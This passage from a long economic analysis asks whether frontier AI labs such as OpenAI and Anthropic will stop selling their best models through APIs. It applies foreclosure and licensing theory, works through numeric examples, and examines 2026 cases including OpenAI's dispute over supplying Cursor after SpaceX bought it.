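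The two writers accepted that a lab can make a profit. They reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. But they worried that a lab has to spend what it earns on the next model. Epoch estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 every year since 2016. The writers compared the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its earnings from the scanner on staying ahead of competitors and needed a rescue by 1980. The comparison is a problem for Kantrowitz's plan, because a lab that closed its API would lose income and still have to pay to develop new models.

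Garicano and Saa-Requejo agreed with Kantrowitz that the owners of scarce computing power were in a strong position. AI chips made up 9% of the output of one of the most advanced production processes at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2025, and were forecast to make up 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo disagreed with Kantrowitz about products, because they expected the rest of the profit to go to organisations that successfully rebuild their work around AI, whoever makes the software.

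Garicano and Saa-Requejo gave the example of a tax authority that wants AI to find suspected fraud. Existing models can already compare files and notice inconsistencies. The hard part for officials is justifying each decision in law and defending it on appeal, and a newer model helps little with that. If most work is like this, a lab that withholds its newest model gains little, because competitors can serve the tax authority almost as well with a model six months old. Garicano and Saa-Requejo thought coding might be different, since a lab may learn from how people use its tools and improve them faster than others can.

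*Up the Stack*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur published in AI as Normal Technology on 10 July 2026, was more optimistic about the labs' prospects. Narayanan and Kapur agreed that selling access to models is a difficult business, because the leading models are similar, customers can switch easily and any lab can cut its price. But they saw the labs moving aggressively into applications and thought this would probably let the labs escape the price competition. They warned that this could lock customers in and weaken competition.

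This supports Kantrowitz's view that products are important, but it does not show that a lab has to withhold anything. As with the software systems Kyars described in May, a lab could tie customers to a product and still sell the model behind it through its API.

Evans gave two reasons to doubt that labs would find products much safer than models. Competitors copy products too. Anthropic had attracted attention with CoWork, which lets AI agents carry out office tasks using plug-ins from other companies, and OpenAI soon launched ChatGPT Work to do much the same. (Evans thought OpenAI's app was chaotic and confusing, so copying a product does not guarantee a good one.)

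The other reason was that the hard part of making software is knowing that a tool should exist and how it should work, not writing the code. Evans gave the example of Frame.io, a service for people working together on videos. A project might have half a dozen video professionals, but 50 people at four companies might need to watch the footage and comment on it. A strong model would help a lab build such a service faster, but the lab would still have to understand what those 50 people need and persuade them to use it. Specialist companies often know their customers better than a lab does, which gives them some protection even when their model is a generation old.

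Kantrowitz's premise looks strongest in coding. The labs' own engineers use the products, customers notice improvements in the model, and many will pay for them. The case is much weaker for tax offices and video studios, where the model is a smaller part of what makes a product useful.

### What Sam Altman ruled out

Kantrowitz based his claim that Altman had disavowed withholding models on two remarks that Big Technology quoted from an interview that week: "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing."

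The words almost certainly come from Altman's conversation with the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy on the podcast Invest Like the Best. Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi、蒸馏和机器人* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation published on 29 July, contains both remarks close together and in the same order. When O'Shaughnessy asked what OpenAI stands for, Altman compared AI to a genie that would soon be able to grant any wish, and said everybody should be able to use it. He then criticised people who want to leave AI in the hands of a small group because they think it is too dangerous for anyone else.

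Altman was therefore talking about who should benefit from AI and who should control it. Nobody had asked whether OpenAI would keep selling its best model through the API. OpenAI could give everyone access to AI through ChatGPT and still refuse to supply companies that make competing products.

Elsewhere in the interview, Altman came closer to rejecting Kantrowitz's scenario. He said OpenAI's business was selling AI that people could use to build things for each other. He wanted to provide the platform and had no interest in making every specialised application or absorbing every company. He also expected much of OpenAI's future computing capacity to serve paying customers, and said that even a modest profit margin on trillions of dollars in revenue would pay for training very large models. A company with that plan needs as many customers as possible, including companies that build their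 own products.

Altman accepted part of Kantrowitz's reasoning about the market but reached the opposite conclusion about the API. According to Huxiu's summary, he thought that intelligence would gradually become a commodity and that OpenAI's lasting advantages would be its computing capacity, its familiar brand and its users' working habits.

Altman had held his position on concentrated power since at least February 2026, when he said that giving one company or country all the power of AI would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety, according to PTI's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. He returned to the theme in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026) reports that he also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing each generation of models to users quickly, because real use reveals problems that a lab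 would miss. This consistency makes it less likely that he was improvising in July and would make a reversal more embarrassing.

But the statements do not bind OpenAI. Altman would have reason to reassure customers whatever the company planned, and he also had a rival to criticise. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) took his August remarks as a barely disguised reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and noted that OpenAI keeps the weights of its own strongest models private.

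A promise of wide access also doesn't set a date, so a lab can intend to sell every model and still have the best one to itself for weeks or months before releasing it. In early September, Altman told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon, with the release of Astra expected within days.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence than its chief executive's interviews, but the evidence is mixed. In August the company decided to stop supplying Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Codex, but in November it put GPT-6.2 Astra on its API on launch day. Neither decision contradicts what Altman said in July.

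## When withholding a model pays more than selling it

Kantrowitz called a lab's choice of strategy "almost a simple calculation" in his Big Technology essay, but he did not work through the numbers. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, because railway companies, patent holders and chemical manufacturers also must decide whether to supply their competitors. Their work gives a lab good reasons to sell even its best model, and a few specific reasons to refuse.

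### One profit to collect

In economics, foreclosure means that a supplier refuses to sell an input to firms that compete with its own products, or sells it to them on worse terms. In the 1970s Robert Bork and Richard Posner, of the Chicago School, argued that a monopolist rarely gains from this. Their argument, which Rey and Tirole summarise in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006), is that customers will pay only so much for the finished product, so there is only one monopoly profit to earn. The supplier of an essential input can collect all of it through the price of that input.

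Suppose a law firm will pay $30 for a contract review, every legal-software company spends $10 per review on everything except the model, and only one lab sells a model that can do the work. The lab can charge these companies up to $20 per review. If it refuses to supply them and sells its own legal product instead, with the same $10 of other costs, it also earns $20, so it gains nothing by shutting them out. If one company has other costs of only $6 because it knows law firms well, the lab could charge that company up to $24 and would earn $4 less per review by replacing it.

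A lab therefore has a profit motive to withhold its model only if it cannot collect the model's full value through the API price.

### When the price does not collect everything

*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) gives one such reason. Suppose a lab sells two competing legal-software companies just enough use of its model to keep legal software at its most profitable price. Once the first company has signed, the lab can make more money by secretly selling extra use to the second. The extra supply lowers the price of legal software, and the first company bears part of the loss. The first company expects this, so it won't pay the full amount.

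If the lab owns a legal product, that loss falls on the lab, and it no longer wants to oversupply the market. In the simplest version of Hart and Tirole's analysis, the lab supplies only its own product. Withholding the model then restores a monopoly profit that the lab could not collect by selling it.

Rey and Tirole show that the problem gets worse as more companies compete to use the input, and disappears if the supplier has to offer everyone the same public terms. They therefore warn that laws against price discrimination can help a monopolist. Labs publish their rates, so secret oversupply should be less of a problem for them. But when a lab charges per token, each customer adds a markup to the lab's price, which makes the finished product too expensive, and the lab sells too little.

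The table shows how much a lab without a product of its own would earn if the largest possible profit were $100. The figures come from Rey and Tirole's equations, assuming a straight-line demand curve and no production costs.

| Companies competing to use the model | Secret individual deals | One public price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $89 | $67 |
| 10 | $33 | $91 |

With ten competing customers and a public price, the lab collects nearly all the profit, because competition keeps the customers' markups low. It could collect the rest by adding a fixed fee for access. Labs do negotiate private discounts with their largest customers, which brings back some of the temptation to oversupply. But a lab with many API customers and published prices doesn't seem to need to withhold its model to make money from it.

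These figures are based on customers having no other supplier. Rey and Tirole also consider a second supplier with higher costs, which is closer to the narrow lead in Kantrowitz's essay. In that case, a supplier with its own product still sells to its competitors, because they would otherwise buy from the second supplier. It charges them slightly less than they would pay there, so it earns income from the sale while leaving them hardly any stronger than if it had refused.

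With the same demand curve, if the second supplier's costs are a tenth of the highest price any customer would pay, the better supplier earns about a fifth more by selling to one competitor than by refusing. Rey and Tirole also find that owning a product and restricting supply to competitors becomes less profitable as the second supplier gets closer to matching the better one. This is a serious problem for the essay's advice that labs with a narrow lead should withhold their models. If the contract-review company can get almost the same quality from another lab, refusing to supply it does little damage, and charging it a high price would do the same damage while bringing in revenue.

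Rey and Tirole's analysis fits AI imperfectly. In their analysis the better supplier has lower costs, whereas a better AI model improves the finished product by an amount the lab may find hard to measure. The lab would also have to charge competitors more than other customers, which it cannot do with a single published price per token. If it cannot or will not set a separate price for competitors, it might refuse to supply them.

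A supplier that competes with its customers may also lose them before it refuses to sell to any of them. Rey and Tirole offer this as an explanation for AT&T's 1995 decision to split off its equipment business. The regional telephone companies bought a lot of AT&T's equipment and were about to compete with it in telephone service. They had reason to fear that AT&T would favour its own service, and might have switched to other manufacturers, so separating the two businesses could have been worth more to AT&T than any advantage of owning both.

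There is little evidence on how often companies use foreclosure this way. Rey and Tirole describe a laboratory experiment by Martin and colleagues (2001) in which a monopolist sold to competing firms. Together, the monopolist and its customers earned close to the full monopoly profit when its offers were public or when it owned one of the competing firms. They often earned less when its offers were secret. A monopolist that owned a competing firm usually kept all the profit, while one without such a firm had to share it more evenly with its customers. Chipty (2001) found that cable television operators that owned channels excluded rival channels. But Mullin and Mullin (1997) concluded that US Steel's acquisition of rights to a huge amount of iron ore in 1905–06 benefited the railways that bought its steel, although another economist disputed this.

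### Why competing labs might sell more

Kantrowitz expected five to seven labs at the frontier, so an analysis of a single leading supplier covers only part of the question. *Licensing the market for technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 2003) studies markets where several companies own technologies that do the same job, and tries to explain why chemical and semiconductor companies license valuable technology to potential competitors.

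Selling a licence affects the seller's profit in two ways. The licensee pays for it, which Arora and Fosfuri call the revenue effect. The licensee also becomes a new competitor and reduces what the seller earns from its own products, which they call the rent-dissipation effect. A monopolist normally loses more profit than it receives in payment, because two competitors together earn less than one monopolist. But when another company already competes in the market, that company bears part of the loss, while the seller keeps the whole payment.

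The table applies Arora and Fosfuri's formula for the gain from one more licence to an example. It uses the same demand curve as before, with a monopoly profit of $100. In the example, two labs sell interchangeable products, each can grant one licence, and licensees hand over all their profit.

| | Lab A earns | Lab B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab grants a licence | $44 | $44 |
| Only A grants a licence | $50 | $25 |
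| Both labs grant a licence | $32 | $32 |

If B refuses to license, A earns $50 by licensing and $44 by refusing. If B licenses, A earns $32 by licensing and $25 by refusing. A earns more by licensing either way, and so does B. So both labs license and earn $32 each, although they would each earn $44 if neither did.

Kantrowitz argued in the essay that competition at the frontier would lower the profit from selling models and push labs to withhold them. Arora and Fosfuri agree that competition lowers profits, but find that it also gives each company a stronger reason to keep selling. A lab that stopped selling would leave the income to the other labs and still face competition from their customers.

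APIs should strengthen this effect. Arora and Fosfuri find that companies grant more licences when writing contracts and transferring technology cost less, and a developer can start using an API within minutes. Most API customers also do not compete with the lab. When a hospital buys access to a model, the lab gets the revenue without losing any sales of its coding tool.

Some of their other findings are more favourable to Kantrowitz. Companies license less when their technologies lead to distinct products, because the new competitor then takes customers mainly from the company that licensed it. Arora and Fosfuri found this pattern in the chemical industry, where licensing was common in petrochemicals and paper production and rare in pharmaceuticals. A coding tool built on Claude may take more customers from Claude Code than from OpenAI's Codex. If so, Anthropic would have more reason to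 refuse to sell access to the model.

Large manufacturers also license less than research companies with no products to protect. As the labs' own product businesses grow, selling model access to competitors should become less attractive. But a research company that licenses freely makes the manufacturers around it license more too. A developer that earns money only from access to its models could similarly lead OpenAI and Anthropic to sell more access to theirs.

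Under some conditions, the market can also settle with every company licensing or with none licensing, because each prefers to do what the others do. Withholding could then last once every leading lab was doing it, even though no lab would want to start alone. Companies therefore have an incentive to agree to withhold together. Before the Second World War, the leading European chemical companies strictly controlled licensing through cartels, which protected their market shares and kept prices high.

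### Easy copying and the value of products

*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) examines why companies that invent something often earn little from it. If an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to the owners of what Teece called complementary assets, the other things a company needs to bring the invention to market, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. Teece's leading example was EMI's CT scanner. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

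Teece's advice depends on how easy the invention is to copy and what else is needed to sell it. In a revised version of *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, he suggests that an inventor with strong protection can license the invention if an ordinary factory or sales network will do. If the invention needs specialised equipment or services, contracts become risky, because one side may have to make an investment that is worthless if the relationship breaks down. The inventor may then do better to build or buy those assets.

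Competitors can match a model within months, but they would need longer to build a large base of customers who have connected their data to a product. That is a good argument for labs to develop products. It's a weaker argument for closing an API, because a lab can build that base and keep selling its model, unless selling makes the model easier to copy.

In Teece's account of the petrochemical industry, companies licensed their production processes but kept control of the catalysts, which make the reactions work. A licensee could analyse a catalyst without learning how to make it, so it had to keep buying from the inventor. An API gives a lab similar control, because customers never receive the weights and the lab can cut them off. But a model's answers can help a competitor train another model, so an API protects a lab less well than a secret catalyst protected a chemical company.

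### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A lab has a new model that is worth $20 a month more to each of 10 million customers than the next best model on sale. The lab's own products reach 4 million of them, and other companies' products reach the other 6 million. The lead lasts six months, until competitors offer a model just as good. The example counts only the extra income from the new model and, for now, ignores the cost of running it.

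If the lab could collect the full $20 from every customer, either directly or through the API, it would earn $200 million a month by selling. If it withheld the model, it would have only the 4 million customers of its own products and would earn $80 million a month. This illustrates the Chicago School's argument that a lab with a perfect way of charging for its model should sell to everyone.

In practice, other companies would use the model to build products that compete with each other and with the lab's own. Suppose this competition lets all customers, including the lab's own, keep half the value. Selling then earns the lab $10 from each of 10 million customers, or $100 million a month. If the lab withholds the model, nobody else can offer an equally good product, so it still collects the full $20 from each of its own 4 million customers. Over six months, selling earns $600 million and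 withholding earns $480 million.

Selling might also help competitors copy the model. If that cuts the lab's lead to three months, the lab earns $300 million by selling. Withholding keeps the lead at six months and still earns $480 million.

| | Income from selling | Income from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The lab collects the full value and leads for 6 months | $1,200m | $480m |
| Competition halves what it collects by selling | $600m | $480m |
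| Selling also cuts the lead to 3 months | $300m | $480m |

If competition halves what the lab collects to $100 million a month, it needs 4.8 months of sales to match the $480 million it would earn by withholding the model. Withholding therefore pays more if selling cuts the lab's lead from six months to less than 4.8.

Withholding the model can also pay more than selling it, even if it has no effect on copying, as long as exclusive use brings the lab enough new customers. If the lab's lead lasts six months whether it sells or withholds, it would need 5 million customers, who would bring in $600 million at $20 a month over that time. That would mean winning over one in six of the people who use other companies' products.

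In general, selling pays more when:

share of the value collected by selling × (lead if sold ÷ lead if withheld) > share of customers the lab's own products reach

In the second row of the table, the left side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than 0.4. In the third row, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than 0.4.

The $20 does not appear in this formula because it multiplies both sides and cancels out. If the new model were worth only $2 more than the next best, selling would earn $60 million over six months and withholding $48 million, so selling would still bring in 25% more. The length of the lead also cancels out, so the result would be the same for a lead of one month instead of six, provided the lead is equally short whether or not the lab sells.

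A narrow lead therefore reduces the reward from both selling and withholding, so it does not favour withholding by itself. The essay's argument works only if a narrow lead also changes one of the ratios in the formula. For example, a lab with close competitors might collect less than 40% of its model's extra value by selling, but still collect the full amount through its own products. Or close competitors might find it especially easy to catch up by copying.

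Withholding the model could still pay more than selling it if exclusive use attracts many new customers to the lab's products. Kantrowitz emphasised this benefit, but a narrow lead is unlikely to produce much of it. A law firm has less reason to change its software for a $2 improvement than for a $20 one.

The lab could also sell to some companies and refuse others. Suppose 3 million of the outside customers use services that do not compete with the lab, such as hospital software, and the lab can collect the full $20 from them. Selling to those services but not to direct competitors would earn it $140 million a month, more than the $100 million from selling to everyone or the $80 million from closing the API. This would work only if the lab could stop competitors from getting access through other customers.

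### How much copying shortens a lead

In the example, withholding the model is better if selling it shrinks the lab's lead by more than a fifth. Distillation is the most likely cause of such a loss.

On 24 June 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had written to US senators about distillation. According to 虎嗅网's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI companies guard against one another, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The operators allegedly exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

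That comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a lab checking one account at a time might see nothing unusual. Anthropic would have had to notice that thousands of accounts were working together.

The labs' contract terms against training competing models seem to restrain some competitors, such as Meta, but they do nothing to stop someone with 25,000 fake accounts. In late June, The Information reported that Meta had restricted its employees' use of Claude and Codex in building AI models, partly because it feared legal trouble if the tools' answers ended up in its training data.

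Anthropic returned to the subject in an August report on catastrophic risks. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, quotes the report's warning that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards, even if the original model was well protected. Supporters of open-source software countered that distilled models also help developers defend themselves against cyberattacks. Anthropic's concern may be sincere, but closing an API to prevent distillation could also protect its income.

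A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that it was basically impossible to prevent distillation completely. A lab that cannot detect the copying might therefore stop selling its model through an API, but that would not end the copying as long as the lab's own products still showed people the model's answers.

Anthropic's figures measure how much material the operators collected, not how much time it saved them. Mozilla estimated in September, when the labs were selling their models, that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. With the shares assumed in the example, the labs would gain by withholding only if that widened the gap to more than 5.5 months. An extra five weeks or so is plausible if open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, but not if most of their progress comes from their own research.

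Even then, withholding would mainly extend a lab's lead over developers that copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own researchers and computing capacity, and they were overtaking each other every month or two while both were selling their models. Closing Anthropic's API would probably not delay OpenAI's next model by much, and OpenAI could sell that model to Anthropic's former customers.

### When computing capacity is scarce

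Serving outside customers also uses computers that a lab could use for its own products or for training its next model. Adding a running cost changes an important result in the invented example. Suppose the new model costs $2 more per customer each month to run than the previous one, while the lab still has a six-month lead either way and collects half the value by selling. Selling then earns $80 million a month after this cost, and withholding earns $72 million.

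If the model is worth only $10 more than the next best, selling earns $30 million a month and withholding earns $32 million. The two strategies earn the same when the model is worth $12 more. The size of the lead now affects which strategy earns more, because the cost of serving 10 million people stays the same when the benefit to each of them shrinks. A narrow lead can therefore favour withholding when computing is expensive.

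A lab may also have too few computers to serve everybody, however much it is willing to spend. If it could run the new model for only 7 million of the 10 million customers, it would earn $70 million a month by selling at $10, less than the $80 million from withholding (again ignoring running costs). But a shortage lets the lab raise its price. If it could charge those 7 million customers about $11.50 each, selling would again earn slightly more than withholding.

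Google faced a shortage of this kind in 2026. The *Financial Times* reported on 28 June that Google had limited Meta's use of Gemini models. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the report, Google told Meta in March that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted, which delayed some of Meta's AI projects. Google and Meta declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

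Meta had been using Gemini to find harmful posts and scams because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that after Google limited Meta's access, Meta told employees to use tokens more efficiently and moved some of the work to its newer model, Muse Spark.

Hart and Tirole also analysed what happens when suppliers do not have enough capacity for everyone. A supplier that owns a product sends its scarce output there first, and independent buyers lose a source of supply. A buyer may then leave the market, or join with a supplier to avoid leaving. Google sells Gemini and also uses it in its own products, some of which compete with Meta's, so it may have had a reason to serve Meta last.

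The available evidence fits an ordinary shortage better than an attempt to weaken Meta. GDN Online, which carried the Reuters story, said Google had also limited several other customers, and that Meta was affected most because its demand was exceptionally high. Google also seems to have lost revenue. Its cloud business brought in $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the figure would have been higher with more computing capacity. Unfilled orders nearly doubled in three months. If Google had been trying to weaken Meta, it would have had no reason to turn away so much other business.

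Google also could not quickly buy enough computers to end the shortage. 虎嗅网 cited an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would together invest about $635 billion in 2026, largely because of AI, and a Morgan Stanley report that memory chips had become about six times as expensive within a year. While computers remain this scarce, a lab can have a sound business reason to limit outside access even if it has no plan to keep its best model from competitors.

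The effect on Meta was much the same as if Google had deliberately refused to sell it the extra capacity. Meta came to rely more on its own models, and by July it was selling them to outside developers in competition with Google.

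## August 2026: labs in competition with their own customers

On 17 August 2026, less than a month after Kantrowitz's essay, the technology news site The Information published an article on whether Anthropic and OpenAI would stop selling their most advanced AI to businesses. According to 龙, The Information talked to researchers at frontier labs and to developers who build applications on the labs' models, and found that people in the industry were openly asking how long the labs would keep selling as before.

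The article described three pressures on the labs to restrict their APIs, starting with safety. The Trump administration, for example, had asked both labs to limit some new models to approved customers at first. A lab can also weaken a model in a dangerous field before selling it, as Anthropic did with Fable's cybersecurity skills. But the lab does not have to weaken the model in its own applications, so a safety rule can leave those applications better than anything a customer can build. If an attacker did serious damage with a purchased model, a lab might decide it was safer to end outside access.

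The other pressures were distillation and profit. Some investors had warned developers that Anthropic might reserve its best technology for its own applications, which could earn more than the API. The Information also reported strong reasons against doing so. Both labs still earned billions of dollars from their APIs, and Anthropic, as the market leader, would risk a major antitrust investigation.

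Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had publicly made a similar point in April. He predicted that eventually only the labs would have the most powerful models and everybody else would get smaller, distilled versions, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Casado sits on the board of Cursor, so he knew the problem first-hand but also had a financial interest in it.

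These conversations and warnings show what people feared, but neither lab had announced a plan to stop selling its models. How the labs treated particular customers in 2026 is a better guide to what they might do.

### Canva and Figma

The Information's newest example of a customer competing with its supplier was Canva, which makes design software. On 17 April, Anthropic had launched Claude Design, which produces slides, websites, prototypes and marketing material from a written description. It can read a company's existing code and design files and apply their style to new work.

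Weeks before the launch, Anthropic had asked Canva and its competitor Figma to join as partners. Shortly before release, Anthropic added so many features that Claude Design competed directly with both companies' products, The Decoder wrote, citing The Information. Figma withdrew. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, resigned from Figma's board on 14 April, three days before the launch, according to SmarterX. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications." Canva kept a role in Claude Design, whose users can export their designs to Canva.

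eWeek's *Anthropic Drops ‘Figma-Killer’ as Canva Goes All-In on AI* reported that Claude Design ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which it was then restricting to cybersecurity partners. A lab following Kantrowitz's strategy would have had an obvious reason to use that model in a new design product, but Anthropic did not. These reports also don't mention Anthropic refusing to sell a model to Canva or Figma. Anthropic entered its customers' market, which is ordinary competition from a supplier and does not require withholding models from them.

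Anthropic lost some customers' trust. In late July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several startup founders had concluded Anthropic could launch a competing tool at any time, and were turning to cheaper open-source models. *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, a Chinese account of that report by 卜, adds that customers were also worried about their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic had stopped letting businesses choose to have none of their data stored, and began keeping it for 30 days. Some companies feared that Anthropic would train on it and use the results to compete with them. Anthropic answered that its staff could not read the stored conversations and that it had promised not to train on them.

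A lab can therefore lose API customers by competing with them, even if it never refuses to sell to anyone. AT&T similarly risked losing buyers for its telephone equipment.

Anthropic's executives have tried to reassure customers. Syed Mohiuddin, who runs its healthcare business, told investors over the summer that it was fair to ask whether Anthropic would take its customers' business. "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," he said, as quoted by Semafor. Both coding companies had survived, but Claude Code had overtaken Cursor in revenue.

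### Harvey and Cursor train their own models

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and is in much the same position as the contract-review company. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May. It was among 13 specialised tools The Information counted by 11 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*. Others were for financial services and small businesses.

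Harvey does not seem to have lost much business immediately. Its president said over the summer that the number of tokens its platform processed had grown 14-fold in six months. Tokens are an imperfect measure of growth because newer software often uses many more of them per task, but such a large increase would be unlikely if many customers had left.

By August, both Harvey and Cursor had begun training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. The reports on Harvey included no test results and no figure for how much of its work these models handle. But a company with expert knowledge may not need a frontier model for a narrow job. In June the hedge fund Bridgewater published a test of a downloadable Chinese model that it had trained further on examples labelled by its own investors. The model scored 84.7% on six document-analysis tasks, while the best frontier models stayed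 below 80% even with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts. If legal work is similar, Harvey could use its own models for routine tasks such as sorting clauses and keep buying frontier models for harder ones.

Cursor and SpaceX's AI division built Grok 4.5 together, released it in July and included it in every Cursor plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). By September, its successor, Grok 4.6, was better regarded by Cursor's users than by the industry generally. But the market research firm IDC (2026) judged that it did not yet have as strong a following among developers, or as strong a record in real projects, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

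Claude was still the most used model family in Cursor at the end of August, so Cursor's own models had not replaced its suppliers'. Cursor was training another model on Colossus, SpaceX's large computing cluster, using data from developers who write code in its editor, whereas Harvey has no owner with a comparable cluster.

Both companies were preparing for the possibility that a lab would withhold a model, and their preparations also make withholding less profitable. Neither company's decision is evidence that a lab was withholding one.

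### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August. It paid $60 billion in shares. A change-of-control clause in OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor got a new owner.

OpenAI used the clause two weeks later. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, it proposed to end supply on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep offering the OpenAI models it already had. But OpenAI said it would stop providing new models immediately, so Cursor would miss Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

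OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. According to the notice, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had also violated OpenAI's terms. State of AI reports that this admission, in April, concerned distillation. SpaceX now owned both companies and Cursor, whose software receives the answers that OpenAI's models give to many programmers. Those answers would be useful for training Grok.

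In the notice, OpenAI also mentioned Astra's abilities, arguing that stronger models gave it a greater responsibility to make sure customers followed its terms. Three weeks earlier, the company had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models.

OpenAI was mainly refusing to sell to one buyer. It had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, even while its own coding tool, Codex, competed with Cursor, and it acted only when Cursor's owner changed. It went on to sell Astra to other developers through its API. It also let programmers keep using its models inside Cursor through their own API accounts, paying OpenAI directly. That exception is difficult to explain if OpenAI wanted to keep its models out of competing tools. It also somewhat weakens the argument about distillation, because the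 models' answers would still have appeared in SpaceX's software. OpenAI's reason was still partly commercial, since preventing distillation also protects its lead.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI's models made up only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. He also expressed disappointment, saying "we've trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business," as tbreak quoted him. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and a share of traffic does not measure how much customers valued the models for their hardest work. The figure also covers only models that Cursor already had, so it cannot measure the harm of not having Astra.

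But Cursor's customers could still choose Claude, Gemini or Grok, so OpenAI alone could not have hurt Cursor very badly. IDC thought the decision would give SpaceX a stronger incentive to make Grok compete directly with the leading coding models. xAI's engineers had responded similarly in January, when they lost access to Claude.

OpenAI never fully carried out the cutoff. It extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the deal would also bring Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its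 Models* (2026).

The agreement adds stronger protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their answers. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both teams, but its announcement didn't describe that progress. This outcome fits OpenAI's original complaint, which was about SpaceX's conduct and could be settled with better safeguards. OpenAI may also have used the threat of a cutoff to get better terms. It resumed selling its newest models to a company that owns a competing lab and coding tool. If OpenAI had wanted to keep those models for Codex, it could have let the contract end.

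### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Hours after OpenAI's announcement on 28 August, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. This was surprising because Anthropic had cut off Windsurf and had broader contractual grounds than OpenAI.

Brown gave no reason. State of AI suggested two, both of which follow from differences between the labs' positions:

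| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Customers may not train competing models | Customers may not build competing products |
| Use in Cursor | About 5% of traffic | The most heavily used models |
| Dependence on SpaceX | None, according to State of AI | Buys computing capacity from it |
| Decision in August | Stop supplying Cursor | Add capacity for Cursor |

The first is revenue. State of AI estimated that if Anthropic had left Cursor, demand for coding models worth several billion dollars a year would have gone to Google and SpaceX. OpenAI had much less to lose. Its withdrawal also gave Anthropic a chance to win the remaining customers, as Arora and Fosfuri's analysis of licensing would suggest.

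The second is computing capacity. Since May, Anthropic had been buying capacity from SpaceX, including part of Colossus, and had linked the deal to higher usage limits for Claude Code and API customers. Cutting off Cursor would have punished a company Anthropic relied on to serve its own customers. The extra computers would also have eased the kind of shortage Anthropic mentioned when it dropped Windsurf.

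State of AI inferred these motives from the companies' circumstances. If revenue was the main reason, Anthropic should keep selling to any competitor that brings in as much business as Cursor, but if the main reason was computing capacity, it could become less willing to sell once it has enough from other suppliers. Cursor's next model will also compete with Claude Code, which will make the relationship harder to maintain.

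Whatever the reason, Anthropic's decision counts against the essay's prediction. A lab would have the most to gain from keeping its model to itself in coding, where Anthropic already had a successful product in Claude Code. Anthropic still chose to sell more of its models' output to a competitor owned by a frontier lab.

### Mythos 5 inside Claude Security

In the same month, Anthropic put a restricted model into Claude Security, a product that checks a company's code for vulnerabilities. It began offering scans with the model, Mythos 5, to Claude Enterprise customers as a public beta. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) describes how Claude Security works.

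A customer submits a program's source code, and Mythos 5 searches it for flaws. For each flaw, the customer gets its type, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested repair. A person has to review the repair before the customer uses it. Anthropic bills the scan by the token, like ordinary use of Claude.

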